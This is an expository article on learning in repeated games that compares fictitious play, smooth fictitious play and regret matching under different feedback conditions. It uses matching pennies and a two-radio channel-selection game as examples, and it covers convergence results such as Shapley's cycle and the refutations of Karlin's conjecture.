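# Learning in games when agents differ and cannot see each other's actions: fictitious play, regret matching and reinforcement learning compared

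## Repeated games, what each player sees, and how learning is judged

Learning in games is the branch of game theory that studies players who play repeatedly and adjust their strategies to what happened before. Much of game theory describes equilibria, states in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Researchers who study learning examine whether players who start out of equilibrium ever reach one, by what steps, and how quickly. Economists use the theory to model people and firms. Engineers apply it to devices that share a resource, such as radios on a common band, and computer scientists apply it to programs that improve by playing against copies of themselves.

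Three families of learning rule recur in this literature. In fictitious play, a player best-responds to the observed frequencies of the opponents' past actions. In regret matching, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to how much better that action would have done in the past than the actions actually played. In payoff-based reinforcement learning, a player raises or lowers an action's weight using only the payoffs received from playing it. The rules available to a player depend on what the player learns after each round. The results also depend on the other players, because many of the known guarantees hold only if everyone follows the same rule.

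### The stage game and two examples

A finite game has a list of players, each with a finite list of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of actions. With two players, u₁(a, b) is what player 1 earns when player 1 plays a and player 2 plays b, and u₂(a, b) is what player 2 earns. With more than two players, b stands for the actions of all the others together. In a repeated game, the same players play this game, called the stage game, in round 1, round 2 and so on, choosing their actions simultaneously in each round.

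A mixed strategy gives each action a probability. A pure strategy puts probability 1 on a single action. If the players use mixed strategies x and y and draw their actions independently, u₁(x, y) is player 1's expected payoff. A best response to y is any strategy x that maximizes u₁(x, y). If two actions are both best responses, so is every mixture of them.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Each cell gives the matcher's payoff and then the mismatcher's.

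| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Matcher: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, one of pure conflict. In the channel game, the players' interests are fully aligned. Two radios each pick channel 1 or channel 2, and each earns 1 if they pick different channels and 0 if they pick the same one.

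| | Radio B: channel 1 | Radio B: channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Radio A: channel 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Radio A: channel 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The radios' payoffs are aligned, so the only problem is coordinating which radio uses which channel. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) gives "dispersion games" as the example of games that reward such asymmetric coordination. In *Learning Equilibria with Partial Information in Decentralized Wireless Networks* (2011), Rose, Perlaza and colleagues study a richer version, in which two transmitters each choose a frequency band and the payoff depends on how well that band carries the signal.

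### What reaches a player after each round

Under *seen actions*, every player learns after each round which action each opponent took. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, describes a player's information as everyone's past actions plus the player's own payoff function. From these, a player can work out the payoff each of its own actions would have given in every past round. It does not learn the opponents' payoffs or the probabilities with which they chose their actions.

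Under *payoff-only feedback*, a player sees only its own action and the resulting payoff each round. In Talebi's version, the player does not know the payoff function or even how many opponents there are. Payoff-only feedback is commonly called bandit feedback, after the slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one arm does not learn what the other arms would have paid.

With *exchanged strategies*, players learn either each other's action probabilities or the expected payoff of each of their own actions against those probabilities. In the second form, which *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls gradient feedback, a player receives one number for each of its actions every round.

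Suppose the matcher plays heads in one round of matching pennies, while the mismatcher chooses to play heads with probability 0.7 and happens to draw tails.

| Condition | What reaches the matcher | What the matcher can tell about tails, which it did not play |
|---|---|---|
| Seen actions | The mismatcher showed tails | Tails would have paid 1 this round |
| Payoff-only feedback | A payoff of −1 | Nothing, until it tries tails |
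| Exchanged strategies | The probability 0.7, or the list 0.4 for heads and −0.4 for tails | Tails was the worse bet, at −0.4 on average |

The opponent's action makes tails look like the better choice, but the exchanged strategy shows that heads was right and the draw was unlucky. A player who sees only actions needs many rounds to estimate the probabilities that an exchanged strategy gives at once. A single action doesn't reveal those probabilities, so the opponents or a common trainer must supply them. For this reason, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, call the assumption that players observe expected payoffs potentially unrealistic. They also describe an intermediate case, in which a player learns the payoff that each of its own actions would have given against the opponents' actual actions, without seeing those actions. A learning rule that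 uses only the player's own payoffs works as well with this information as it would if the player saw the actions.

In games as small as these two, a player who sees only their own payoffs can sometimes work out what the other player did. A matcher who knows the rules, for example, can deduce from a payoff of −1 that the other coin showed the opposite side from their own. Seeing only payoffs limits a player when they do not know the payoff table, when payoffs are noisy, or when several combinations of actions would have produced the same payoff.

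Radios are often in that position. *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) covers the theory of several learners who share a set of options and lose when they collide. It traces this theory to cognitive radio, meaning radios that learn their surroundings and pick their own settings. Such a device cannot sense several channels at once. It can also miss a transmitter that is out of its range but interferes at the receiver, which engineers call the hidden node problem. Low-power devices in the "internet of things" may not listen for other transmitters at all. They transmit and wait for an acknowledgement from the base station. If none comes, the payoff is 0, and the device cannot tell a collision from a bad channel. *Decentralized Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits with No Collision Information* (2020) notes an exception: if channels never fail on their own, a payoff of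 0 can only mean a collision. This is true of the channel game as it stands. If a free channel lost one transmission in five, a radio could no longer infer the other's choice from a single 0.

Rose and colleagues point out that to see each other's actions, radios would have to broadcast their choices and stay synchronized, so that each knows when to transmit and when to listen. Payoff-only feedback takes one short message from a receiver to its own transmitter.

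### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Matching pennies has exactly one, in which each player shows heads with probability 1/2. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability q, the matcher's expected payoff is 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so the matcher is willing to mix only at q = 1/2. By the same calculation, the mismatcher is willing to mix only if the matcher shows heads with probability 1/2. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because one player would always gain by showing the other side.

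The channel game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them the radios use different channels and each earns 1 per round. In the third, both radios randomise. If radio B picks channel 1 with probability y, radio A earns 1 − y on average on channel 1 and y on channel 2. Radio A will randomise only if these are equal, so y = 1/2, and the same reasoning applies to radio B. The radios then collide half the time, and each earns 1/2 per round on average. Neither can earn more by changing its strategy alone, but each would earn 1 if they used different channels.

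Nash equilibrium assumes that players randomise independently. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) observes, learning in repeated games generally does not settle quickly into independent randomising, because all the players react to a shared history. Two weaker equilibrium concepts allow the players' actions to be correlated. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions from a joint distribution and privately recommends to each player its own action. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player, after seeing its recommendation, gains by doing something else while the others obey. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player gains by refusing in advance and playing one fixed action instead. Rose and colleagues explain that the player decides whether to obey after hearing the recommendation in the first case and before hearing it in the second.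 The definitions do not require a real mediator and apply to any joint distribution, including how often the players have used each combination of actions so far.

In the channel game, using a fair coin to assign the radios to (1, 2) or (2, 1) is a correlated equilibrium and gives each radio a payoff of 1. A joint distribution is a correlated equilibrium of this game exactly when each of the two collision-free outcomes is at least as likely as each of the two collisions. In matching pennies, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. For both players to be willing to follow their recommendations, each cell must be at least as likely as the next one around the table, and the last at least as likely as the first, so all four have probability 1/4.

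Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In both example games, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide because each player has only two actions. A player who switches to "always channel 1" changes only the rounds in which the mediator would have said channel 2. With more actions, coarse correlated equilibrium can be a very weak requirement. Xu and Zhao warn that some coarse correlated equilibria use only strictly dominated actions, which are inferior whatever the opponents do.

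### Regret and the exploitability gap

Regret measures one player's record. After T rounds it is the payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the payoff the player actually earned:

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ u₁(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u₁(aₜ, bₜ)

If both radios alternate between the channels in step (1, 2, 1, 2), they collide in all 100 rounds and earn nothing. Either would have earned 50 by staying on channel 1, so each has a regret of 50. A rule is *no-regret* if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round goes to zero. Regret is calculated as if the opponents would have acted the same way whatever the player did. This assumption is harmless against a fixed schedule but may not be against an opponent who is also learning. Internal regret, a finer measure, is how much the player would have gained by replacing one particular action with another in every round where it used that action.

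The record of joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive regret, and a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive internal regret.

The exploitability gap judges a pair of strategies instead. It adds up what each player could gain by deviating alone:

G(x, y) = [maxₐ u₁(a, y) − u₁(x, y)] + [max_b u₂(x, b) − u₂(x, y)]

The gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, where the players show heads with probabilities p and q, it equals |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|, which is 0 when both probabilities are 1/2, 0.4 if one player drifts to 0.7, and 2 if both play pure strategies. For zero-sum games many authors call it the duality gap. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) argues for it over any distance between probability distributions, because such a distance has no strategic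 meaning: the same drift from 1/2 costs more when the stakes are higher. The gap does not measure how well the players are doing, since it is zero at the channel game's mixed equilibrium, where half the transmissions fail.

### Average play and last play

Average play is the frequency of each action over all rounds so far, and last play is the set of strategies in use in the current round. Average play can be at equilibrium while last play is far from it. Suppose the coins in matching pennies cycle through heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-tails and tails-heads. Each player shows heads half the time, so average play has a gap of zero, but last play has a gap of 2 in every round because both strategies are pure. The radios that alternate in step are a worse case. Each radio's frequencies are 1/2 and 1/2, which is the mixed equilibrium, but they never get a message through, and the collisions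 appear only in the joint record of their actions.

*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) also gives a practical reason to care about last play. Averaging a strategy over time is easy when it is a short table of probabilities, but nobody has a clear way to compute the average when it is a neural network. A guarantee about last play must also hold at every round, not only at a final round named in advance. Otherwise, as Cai and colleagues remark, a player could meet it by running any no-regret rule for T − 1 rounds and playing the average in round T.

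### Uncoupled rules, protocols and self-play

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoff functions, though they may depend on the others' strategies and the player's own payoffs. The reason is that a player can often see what others do but seldom knows why. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, add that without this restriction the problem becomes trivial, since a designer could tailor the rule to each game. They call a rule *radically uncoupled* if it does not use the opponents' actions either, so it works with payoff-only feedback. Usage varies, which causes confusion. Talebi writes "completely uncoupled" for the radical kind, while Fiegel and colleagues write plain "uncoupled" even though they also rule out observing the opponent's action. In zero-sum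 games the weaker restriction has little effect, because a player who knows its own payoffs knows the opponent's.

A *protocol* is the learning rule an agent runs together with the format of any messages it sends and accepts. *Self-play* is learning in which one designer's procedure controls all the players. Cai and colleagues credit it with the superhuman programs for Go and poker. A rule can be uncoupled and still depend on self-play, because uncoupledness limits what a player knows but doesn't restrict who chose the opponent's rule. In one algorithm by Fiegel and colleagues, neither player sees the other's actions, but both start from a shared random number that makes them experiment in the same rounds, and an opponent from another designer would not have that number.

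Radios that share a band often come from different designers. The IEEE 802.11 working group writes the standards for Wi-Fi, and 3GPP writes those for 5G NR-U, the version of 5G that runs in unlicensed spectrum. *Coexistence analysis of Wi-Fi 6E and 5G NR-U* (2025) studies the two in the 6 GHz band, where both are newcomers and neither has a prior claim. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest on this problem. It reported in 2017 that the preliminary event tested 19 teams' radio designs against and alongside one another in 475 matches without human control. MIT's seminar on the contest, *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), described the task as "coordination without co-design".

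In *Deep-Reinforcement Learning Multiple Access for Heterogeneous Wireless Networks*, Yu, Wang and Liew (2017) place a learning radio on a channel with two older kinds of radio. One uses TDMA, which means it transmits in fixed, repeating time slots. The other uses ALOHA, which in its simplest form means it transmits at random with a fixed probability. The learning radio does not know which protocols the others run. Even if it did, it could not exchange strategies with them, because neither can announce its probabilities or read an announcement.

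## Proofs for fictitious play, which needs every action to be seen

A radio that can detect which channels its neighbours use, but not the probabilities with which they choose them, has enough information for fictitious play, the oldest rule in the theory, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, note that it began as a method for computing Nash equilibria, or perhaps as a model of how a player thinks through a game before playing it. Economists later read it as a description of how players learn.

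### The rule, step by step

1. Keep a count for each action the opponent can take. The counts may start at zero, or at positive weights that express a prior hunch.
2. After each round, add 1 to the count of the action the opponent took.
3. Divide each count by their total. This gives the opponent's frequencies, ŷ.
4. Play an action a that maximizes u₁(a, ŷ), the expected payoff against an opponent who draws actions from those frequencies. If several actions tie, any of them will do.

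A matcher who has seen seven heads and three tails expects 0.4 from heads and −0.4 from tails, and so shows heads. In most modern work both players update at the same time, but Berger (2006) points out that Brown's original players took turns.

Fictitious play requires a player to see the opponent's action in every round and to know its own payoff function. It never uses the opponent's payoffs, so it is uncoupled. Instead of counting the opponent's actions, the player can keep a running total of what each of its own actions would have earned against the opponent's past play, and choose the action with the highest total. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, stresses how little this demands, since the player only has to rank its actions by past performance. But the player must still know what the actions it did not play would have earned, which payoff-only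 feedback does not reveal.

Fudenberg and Kreps justify the counting by supposing that a player believes its rival draws from one fixed but unknown mixed strategy. With a Dirichlet prior, whose parameters act like imaginary past observations, Bayes' rule then gives exactly the frequencies in step 3. But this belief is false whenever the rival is also learning, and Fudenberg and Kreps ask "why should a player imagine that his rivals are so different from himself?" The rule is also short-sighted, and a patient opponent can exploit it by choosing actions that shape the counts.

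### Two radios that always collide

Suppose that both radios in the channel game start with empty counts and break ties in favour of channel 1.

| Round | Each radio's count of the other on channels 1 and 2 | Both radios play | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 (tie) | Channel 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | Channel 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 (tie) | Channel 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 and 1 | Channel 2 | 0 |

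The pattern repeats forever, so fictitious play itself can lead the radios to alternate in step. The share of rounds in which each radio plays each action approaches the mixed equilibrium, but the radios earn nothing, and each radio's regret keeps growing by 1/2 per round.

The radios can collide forever even if their counts never tie. In *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Vidal starts two agents with weights of 1 and 1.5 on the other's two actions. With these weights, the radios' counts run (1, 1.5), (2, 1.5), (2, 2.5) and so on, and the radios still collide in every round. Fudenberg and Kreps build a similar case from the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Their players earn zero in every round while the frequencies of their actions approach the mixed equilibrium of 2/3 and 1/3. A third player who counted the two radios' actions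 separately would expect them to collide half the time, although they always do. Counting their joint actions would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Fudenberg and Kreps report that this example is fragile when each player has two actions, since for almost all payoffs the players' actions become uncorrelated in the long run. They conjecture that more robust examples exist in larger games. The fragility is less reassuring to a designer of radios, because two devices from one factory share payoffs, starting weights and tie-breaking by design.

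*Belief Affirming in Learning Processes* (Monderer, Samet and Sela, 1997) explains what goes wrong in general. It compares the payoff that a fictitious player expects in the next round with the player's average payoff so far. The expected payoff is the average that the best fixed action would have earned against the opponent's past play, so the difference between the two equals the player's regret per round. The paper's "Rosy Theorem" proves that a fictitious player always expects at least as much as it has earned on average, so this regret is never negative.

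They also prove when the optimism fades. A player who could include the current round in its counts before choosing would have no regret. The real player acts differently from this imaginary one only in rounds just before it switches actions, and each of those rounds adds to its regret at most the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the game. Regret is therefore at most that difference times the number of switches. If switches become rare as a share of all rounds, regret per round goes to zero, whatever the opponents do. The colliding radios switch in every round, so the bound doesn't show that their regret per round goes to zero.

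### Smooth fictitious play

A natural remedy is to let chance separate the players, and the mildest version randomizes only ties. Sela and Herreiner (1999), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, prove that in pure coordination games, players who remember the whole history almost surely end up coordinating with others who do the same, provided that an indifferent player picks each best reply with positive probability. If two radios start with empty counts and break ties with fair coins, each tie gives them an even chance of landing on different channels, after which neither ever switches. A failed attempt causes two collisions and brings back the tie, so the radios lose two rounds on average. From Vidal's starting weights no tie ever occurs, so random tie-breaking has no effect.

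Smooth fictitious play, also called stochastic fictitious play, randomizes every choice. The player still counts, but plays better actions with higher probability instead of always playing the best one. A common form is the softmax rule:

P(a) = exp(u₁(a, ŷ)/β) / Σ_c exp(u₁(c, ŷ)/β)

β sets the amount of randomness. As β shrinks, the rule approaches ordinary fictitious play. Fudenberg and Kreps produce the same kind of behaviour by adding small random shocks to each player's payoffs, which only that player sees. The player then strictly prefers one action in each round, but the choice looks random to everyone else.

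In the channel game, random choices break the symmetry between the radios, and learning then amplifies the difference. Suppose radio A has used channel 1 with frequency 1/2 + d, slightly more than half the time, and radio B with frequency 1/2 − d. Radio A now picks channel 1 with probability of about 1/2 + d/(2β). If β is below 1/2, this exceeds A's past frequency, so A leans further towards channel 1 and B leans further away. The mixed equilibrium is then unstable, and the radios move towards different channels. With β = 0.25 and Vidal's weights, the radios have a 43% chance of picking different channels in the first round, and in the long run they collide in about 4% of rounds. With β = 0.1, the first-round chance falls to 21%, but the long-run collision rate drops below one in 10,000.

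Smoothing also lets the players' current play converge to a mixed equilibrium. In ordinary fictitious play of matching pennies, the players switch between heads and tails forever, so their current play never reaches equilibrium. Fudenberg and Kreps object that players who switch between pure strategies in ever longer cycles have not learned to play a mixed strategy, so they require the probabilities the players actually use to converge. They prove that, with payoff shocks, this happens with probability one in games where each player has two actions and the only equilibrium is mixed. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2002) extends convergence from any starting point to four classes of games, including zero-sum and potential games. It replaces the random process with a differential equation for its expected motion and studies where the solutions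 go.

Smoothing introduces a small error, proportional to β, because the resting points of smoothed play are only approximate Nash equilibria. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) uses this fact and identifies which mixed equilibria smoothed play can settle on. If an equilibrium meets a condition called local uniform stability, play that starts nearby settles there under every smooth form of the rule, and averaging gives an error that falls as T^(−1/2). If the equilibrium is not uniformly stable, play fails to settle on it under some forms of smoothing.

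### Where the frequencies converge, and Shapley's cycle

In ordinary two-player fictitious play, if the frequencies of play converge, their limit is a Nash equilibrium. An action that does worse than another against the limiting frequencies eventually stops being a best response, so its share of play falls to zero.

Whether the frequencies converge depends on the game. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games they approach the set of Nash equilibria from any start and under any tie-breaking rule. Monderer and colleagues add that the average payoff approaches the value of the game, the amount each side can guarantee itself. Both players are optimistic by the Rosy Theorem, but neither can stay too optimistic because one player gains what the other loses.

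Moon lists the other main classes. Fictitious play converges in games where one player has two actions and the other has two or more, provided the payoffs have no special coincidences. With such coincidences, some tie-breaking rules prevent convergence even in a two-by-two game. Fictitious play also converges in potential games, where a single function of everyone's actions tracks each player's gain or loss from changing its own action. The channel game is a potential game because both radios always earn the same. The frequencies therefore converge even for the colliding radios, so convergence of frequencies can mean very little.

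Lloyd Shapley published the classic failure in 1964. In a version with payoffs of 2 and 1, each player has three actions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Row 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If play starts at row 1 and column B, the column player prefers C against row 1 and eventually switches. The row player then prefers row 2 against C, the column player prefers A against row 2, and so on through all six cells with nonzero payoffs, until play returns to the start. Before switching, a player must see enough of the opponent's new action to outweigh the whole earlier record, so the time spent at each cell grows exponentially and the frequencies never stop oscillating.

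Monderer and colleagues prove in a few lines that the frequencies don't converge to equilibrium. The only equilibrium has each player use every action a third of the time, and it pays each player 1. If the frequencies converged to it, each player's expected payoff would approach 1. By the Rosy Theorem, neither player's average payoff could then exceed 1 in the long run, so the two averages could not add up to more than 2. But play cycles through cells that each pay the two players a total of 3.

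Shapley's cycle is nearly the reverse of the collision example, and clearly better for a player who cares about payoffs. The frequencies of play never converge, but the players switch actions less and less often, so regret per round vanishes for both of them and the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The players also earn more in total than they would at the Nash equilibrium.

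### How fast: Karlin's conjecture and its refutations

Robinson's proof guarantees convergence in zero-sum games, but only very slowly. If the players have m and n actions, the gap of average play after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). In a 10-by-10 game the exponent is −1/18, so halving the bound takes 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the rate is t^(−1/2) in every such game, so halving the bound would take only four times as many rounds.

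Rock-paper-scissors behaves as Karlin expected. Wang (2025) writes out the path of play in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. With a fixed order for breaking ties, both players play the first action once, the second three times, the third five times, the first seven times, and so on through the odd numbers. The gap after t rounds is twice the leading action's score, divided by t. That action scores zero against itself, so the top score can rise only when play switches. The gap is 0.044 after 900 rounds and 0.022 after 3,600.

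The conjecture has a strong form, which allows ties to be broken in any way, and a weak form, which covers only fixed tie-breaking rules or games without ties. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refuted the strong form. In its game, both players pick one of n actions, and the row player wins 1 if they match. An adversary who breaks each tie in the most harmful way can slow convergence to a rate of t^(−1/n). We can infer little about ordinary players from this result, because the adversary's choices change over time in response to the play. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono later proved the t^(−1/2) rate in the same game for players who break ties in a fixed order.

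Wang's result refuted the weak form. The game has 10 actions per player, and no tie occurs after the first round, yet the gap falls only as t^(−1/3). Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and both players use the tenth only once, to set the starting scores. Play stays inside one copy for a while and then moves to the next. The payoffs between copies cancel earlier progress, so each visit behaves like a fresh start. The kth visit lasts on the order of k² rounds and raises the top score by an amount of order k. After k visits, about 36k³ rounds have passed and the top score is about 2k², so the gap is proportional to 1/k, and therefore to t^(−1/3). Wang used a brute-force search to find payoffs that produce this timing.

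Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that no single bound of order t^(−c), with c > 0, holds for the gap in all games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game whose gap falls as t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first round.

The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and divides play into phases. Phase q takes about 9q rounds and raises the top score by 1. The enlarged game keeps the original payoffs and adds actions that force play to repeat earlier phases. Phases q to 2q − 1 form a bundle, which lasts on the order of q² rounds and adds q to the top score. An extra "endpoint" action trails the leader until the bundle ends, then overtakes it. After one round of the endpoint action, play moves to a group of "reset" actions. The early ones lower the scores of all the old actions, and the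 late ones raise them back into the pattern for phase q + 1, so the next bundle starts there and not at phase 2q. The reset also lasts on the order of q² rounds, during which the top score hardly moves. Over many bundles, the time grows as q³ and the top score as q², so the top score divided by time falls as t^(−1/3). Repeating the step on the enlarged game gives t^(−1/4), and so on.

The difficulty is that one fixed payoff table must produce the right sequence for every q. The proof expresses the scores and play counts as polynomials in q, so that finitely many equations between coefficients cover infinitely many phases. The construction was developed with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and verified in the proof checker Lean.

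| k | Actions per player | Gap after t rounds | Extra rounds needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| 5 | 31 | t^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 256 times |

These sizes are not the smallest possible, since Abernethy and colleagues also give a 7-by-7 game with the t^(−1/3) rate. The worst possible rate for a game of a given size is still unknown. In their games with n actions, the exponent shrinks like 1/√n, while Robinson's bound allows it to shrink like 1/n. The slow games are carefully constructed. Earlier experiments suggested that Karlin's rate holds, and proofs confirm it for generalized versions of rock-paper-scissors when both players start alike and break ties alike, but nobody has characterized the games in which it holds.

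Fictitious play can be even slower outside zero-sum games. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, note that it can take exponentially long to converge in potential games. They also note that exponential time may pass before it chooses an equilibrium action even once, a result they credit to an earlier version of Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2013), *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play*. Their own variant is much faster in zero-sum games. Ordinary fictitious play gives the newest action a weight of 1/t in the average. They instead choose the weight that most reduces the players' joint gap, with a small minimum to keep the process from getting stuck, and prove that the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/t with a constant that depends on the game. Both players must use the same weight, so the method suits a program that controls both sides.

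### Average play that never comes to rest

Robinson proved that the frequencies approach the *set* of equilibria. When a game has many equilibria, the frequencies may never converge to a single one. In Moon's simplest example, the row player has two actions and the column player has three. The table lists the row player's payoffs, and the column player's payoffs are their negatives.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
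|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Any strategy that plays Top between 1/4 and 3/4 of the time guarantees the row player a payoff of 1/4, so all of them are optimal. While the row player's frequency of Top is inside this range, the column player answers with Right. Right gives the row player the same payoff from either row, so the row player keeps repeating whichever row is ahead until the frequency leaves the range at the far end. The column player then chooses Left or Middle, which soon makes the row player switch, and the frequency moves back across the range. Moving from 3/4 to 1/4 means playing Bottom until the record of play is three times as long, so each crossing takes longer than the one before, but the crossings never stop.

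Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can prevent this. The theorem covers games without strictly dominated actions in which one player's equilibrium strategies all use every action and fill a region of positive size. That player must also start outside the region, as a player with empty counts does. If the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the equilibrium is almost always unique, so the theorem does not apply. Games with round-number payoffs are more likely to meet its conditions.

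The exploitability gap still goes to zero, so the frequencies approach the set of equilibria even though they keep wandering. But a player who does not know the payoff table cannot calculate the gap, and might reasonably decide to stop learning once its own frequencies settle. In these games the frequencies never settle, so the player would never stop learning.

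## Proofs for regret matching, with and without seen actions

A player using fictitious play chooses whichever action looks best, so a tiny change in the record can reverse its choice, and two identical radios can keep switching together. A player using regret matching keeps the same record but gives some probability to every action that would have done better than the player's actual play, with more probability for larger gains. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) introduced the rule and proved its main guarantee in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*.

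Hart and Mas-Colell arrived at regret matching through fictitious play. They started from a zero-sum game in which a planner chooses a combination of actions for all the players of the original game, and a critic names one player and one switch, such as "use channel 2 whenever the planner picks channel 1". The critic earns what that player would gain from the switch. The planner's optimal strategies are exactly the correlated equilibria of the original game, so by Robinson's theorem fictitious play of the zero-sum game converges to them. But the planner chooses for everybody, and Hart and Mas-Colell wanted a rule that each player could run alone.

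### Regret for each action

The simpler form of the rule keeps one running total for each action. After T rounds, the total for action k is

r(k) = Σₜ [u₁(k, bₜ) − u₁(aₜ, bₜ)]

This is how much more the player would have earned by playing k in every round. In the next round, the player chooses k with probability

P(k) = r(k)⁺ / Σ_c r(c)⁺

where r⁺ stands for r if r is positive and for 0 otherwise. If no total is positive, the player may choose anything.

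To update the totals, the player must know the payoff each of its other actions would have given in the round just played. This normally requires seeing the opponents' actions and knowing its own payoff function, as in fictitious play. The rule is uncoupled because it does not use the opponents' payoffs.

In the channel game, suppose both radios happen to start on channel 1.

| Round | Radio A's totals for channels 1 and 2 | Radio B's totals | Channels played by A and B | Payoff to each |
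|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | each tosses a fair coin, say 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 |

The first two rounds are the same as in fictitious play. With totals of (1, 1), however, the formula makes each radio randomise, and half the time they land on different channels. If A lands on channel 1 and B on channel 2, A's total for channel 2 and B's total for channel 1 both fall to 0, because either radio would have caused a collision by switching. Each radio then has a positive total only for its current channel, so neither moves again. If round 3 brings another collision, the totals become (1, 2) or (2, 1) for both radios, and they separate in round 4 with probability 4/9. By the end of round 5 they have separated with probability 0.85. Radios can also separate without an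 exact tie. Two radios that both have totals of (1, 1.5) pick different channels with probability 0.48, whereas fictitious players with those weights collide forever.

Regret per round goes to zero under this rule whatever the opponents do. The proof rests on a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956. The positive totals r(k)⁺ are treated as the coordinates of a vector. If the opponents play b in the next round, the total for action k changes on average by u₁(k, b) − Σ_c P(c)u₁(c, b). The sum of these changes, each multiplied by r(k)⁺, is zero because the probabilities are proportional to the r(k)⁺. The expected change is therefore always at right angles to the vector, and by Pythagoras a step at right angles adds only its own squared length to the vector's squared length. With m actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, that is at most m per round, so the vector's length after T rounds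 is at most about √(mT). *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound throughout its analysis. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, regret is at most about 141 in total, or 0.014 per round.

For fictitious play, the corresponding bound depends on how often the player switches actions. Smooth fictitious play avoids this problem, but its randomness leaves a small permanent error. Regret matching has neither drawback, as Hart and Mas-Colell point out, because it gives inferior actions no probability. If every player uses this form of the rule, the empirical distribution of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

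### Regret for each switch

With three or more actions, a player can have no regret for any single action and still make a systematic mistake. Suppose two radios share three channels for 60 rounds.

| Rounds | Radio A | Radio B | Payoff to each per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Channel 1 | Channel 1 | 0 |
| 20 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | 1 |
| 20 | Channel 3 | Channel 2 | 1 |

Each radio earns 40. The other radio spent 20 rounds on each channel, so any fixed channel would also have earned 40, and neither radio has regret for any action. But A would have earned 60 if it had moved to channel 2 every time it chose channel 1. The record is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

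Hart and Mas-Colell's main rule therefore tracks regret for each switch from an action j to an action k:

D(j, k) = (1/T) Σ [u₁(k, bₜ) − u₁(j, bₜ)], summed over the rounds in which the player chose j

In the example, A's D(1, 2) is 20/60, or 1/3. If the player's latest action was j, it switches to each other action k with probability D(j, k)⁺/μ and otherwise repeats j. The constant μ must be large enough to leave some probability of repeating. Any value above (m − 1) times the largest payoff difference between two actions is enough, where m is the number of actions. A larger μ makes the player switch less often, which affects the speed of learning but not the limit.

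By the theorem, if every player uses this rule, the record of joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The rule needs more memory. For example, a radio with ten channels must store 90 numbers instead of 10.

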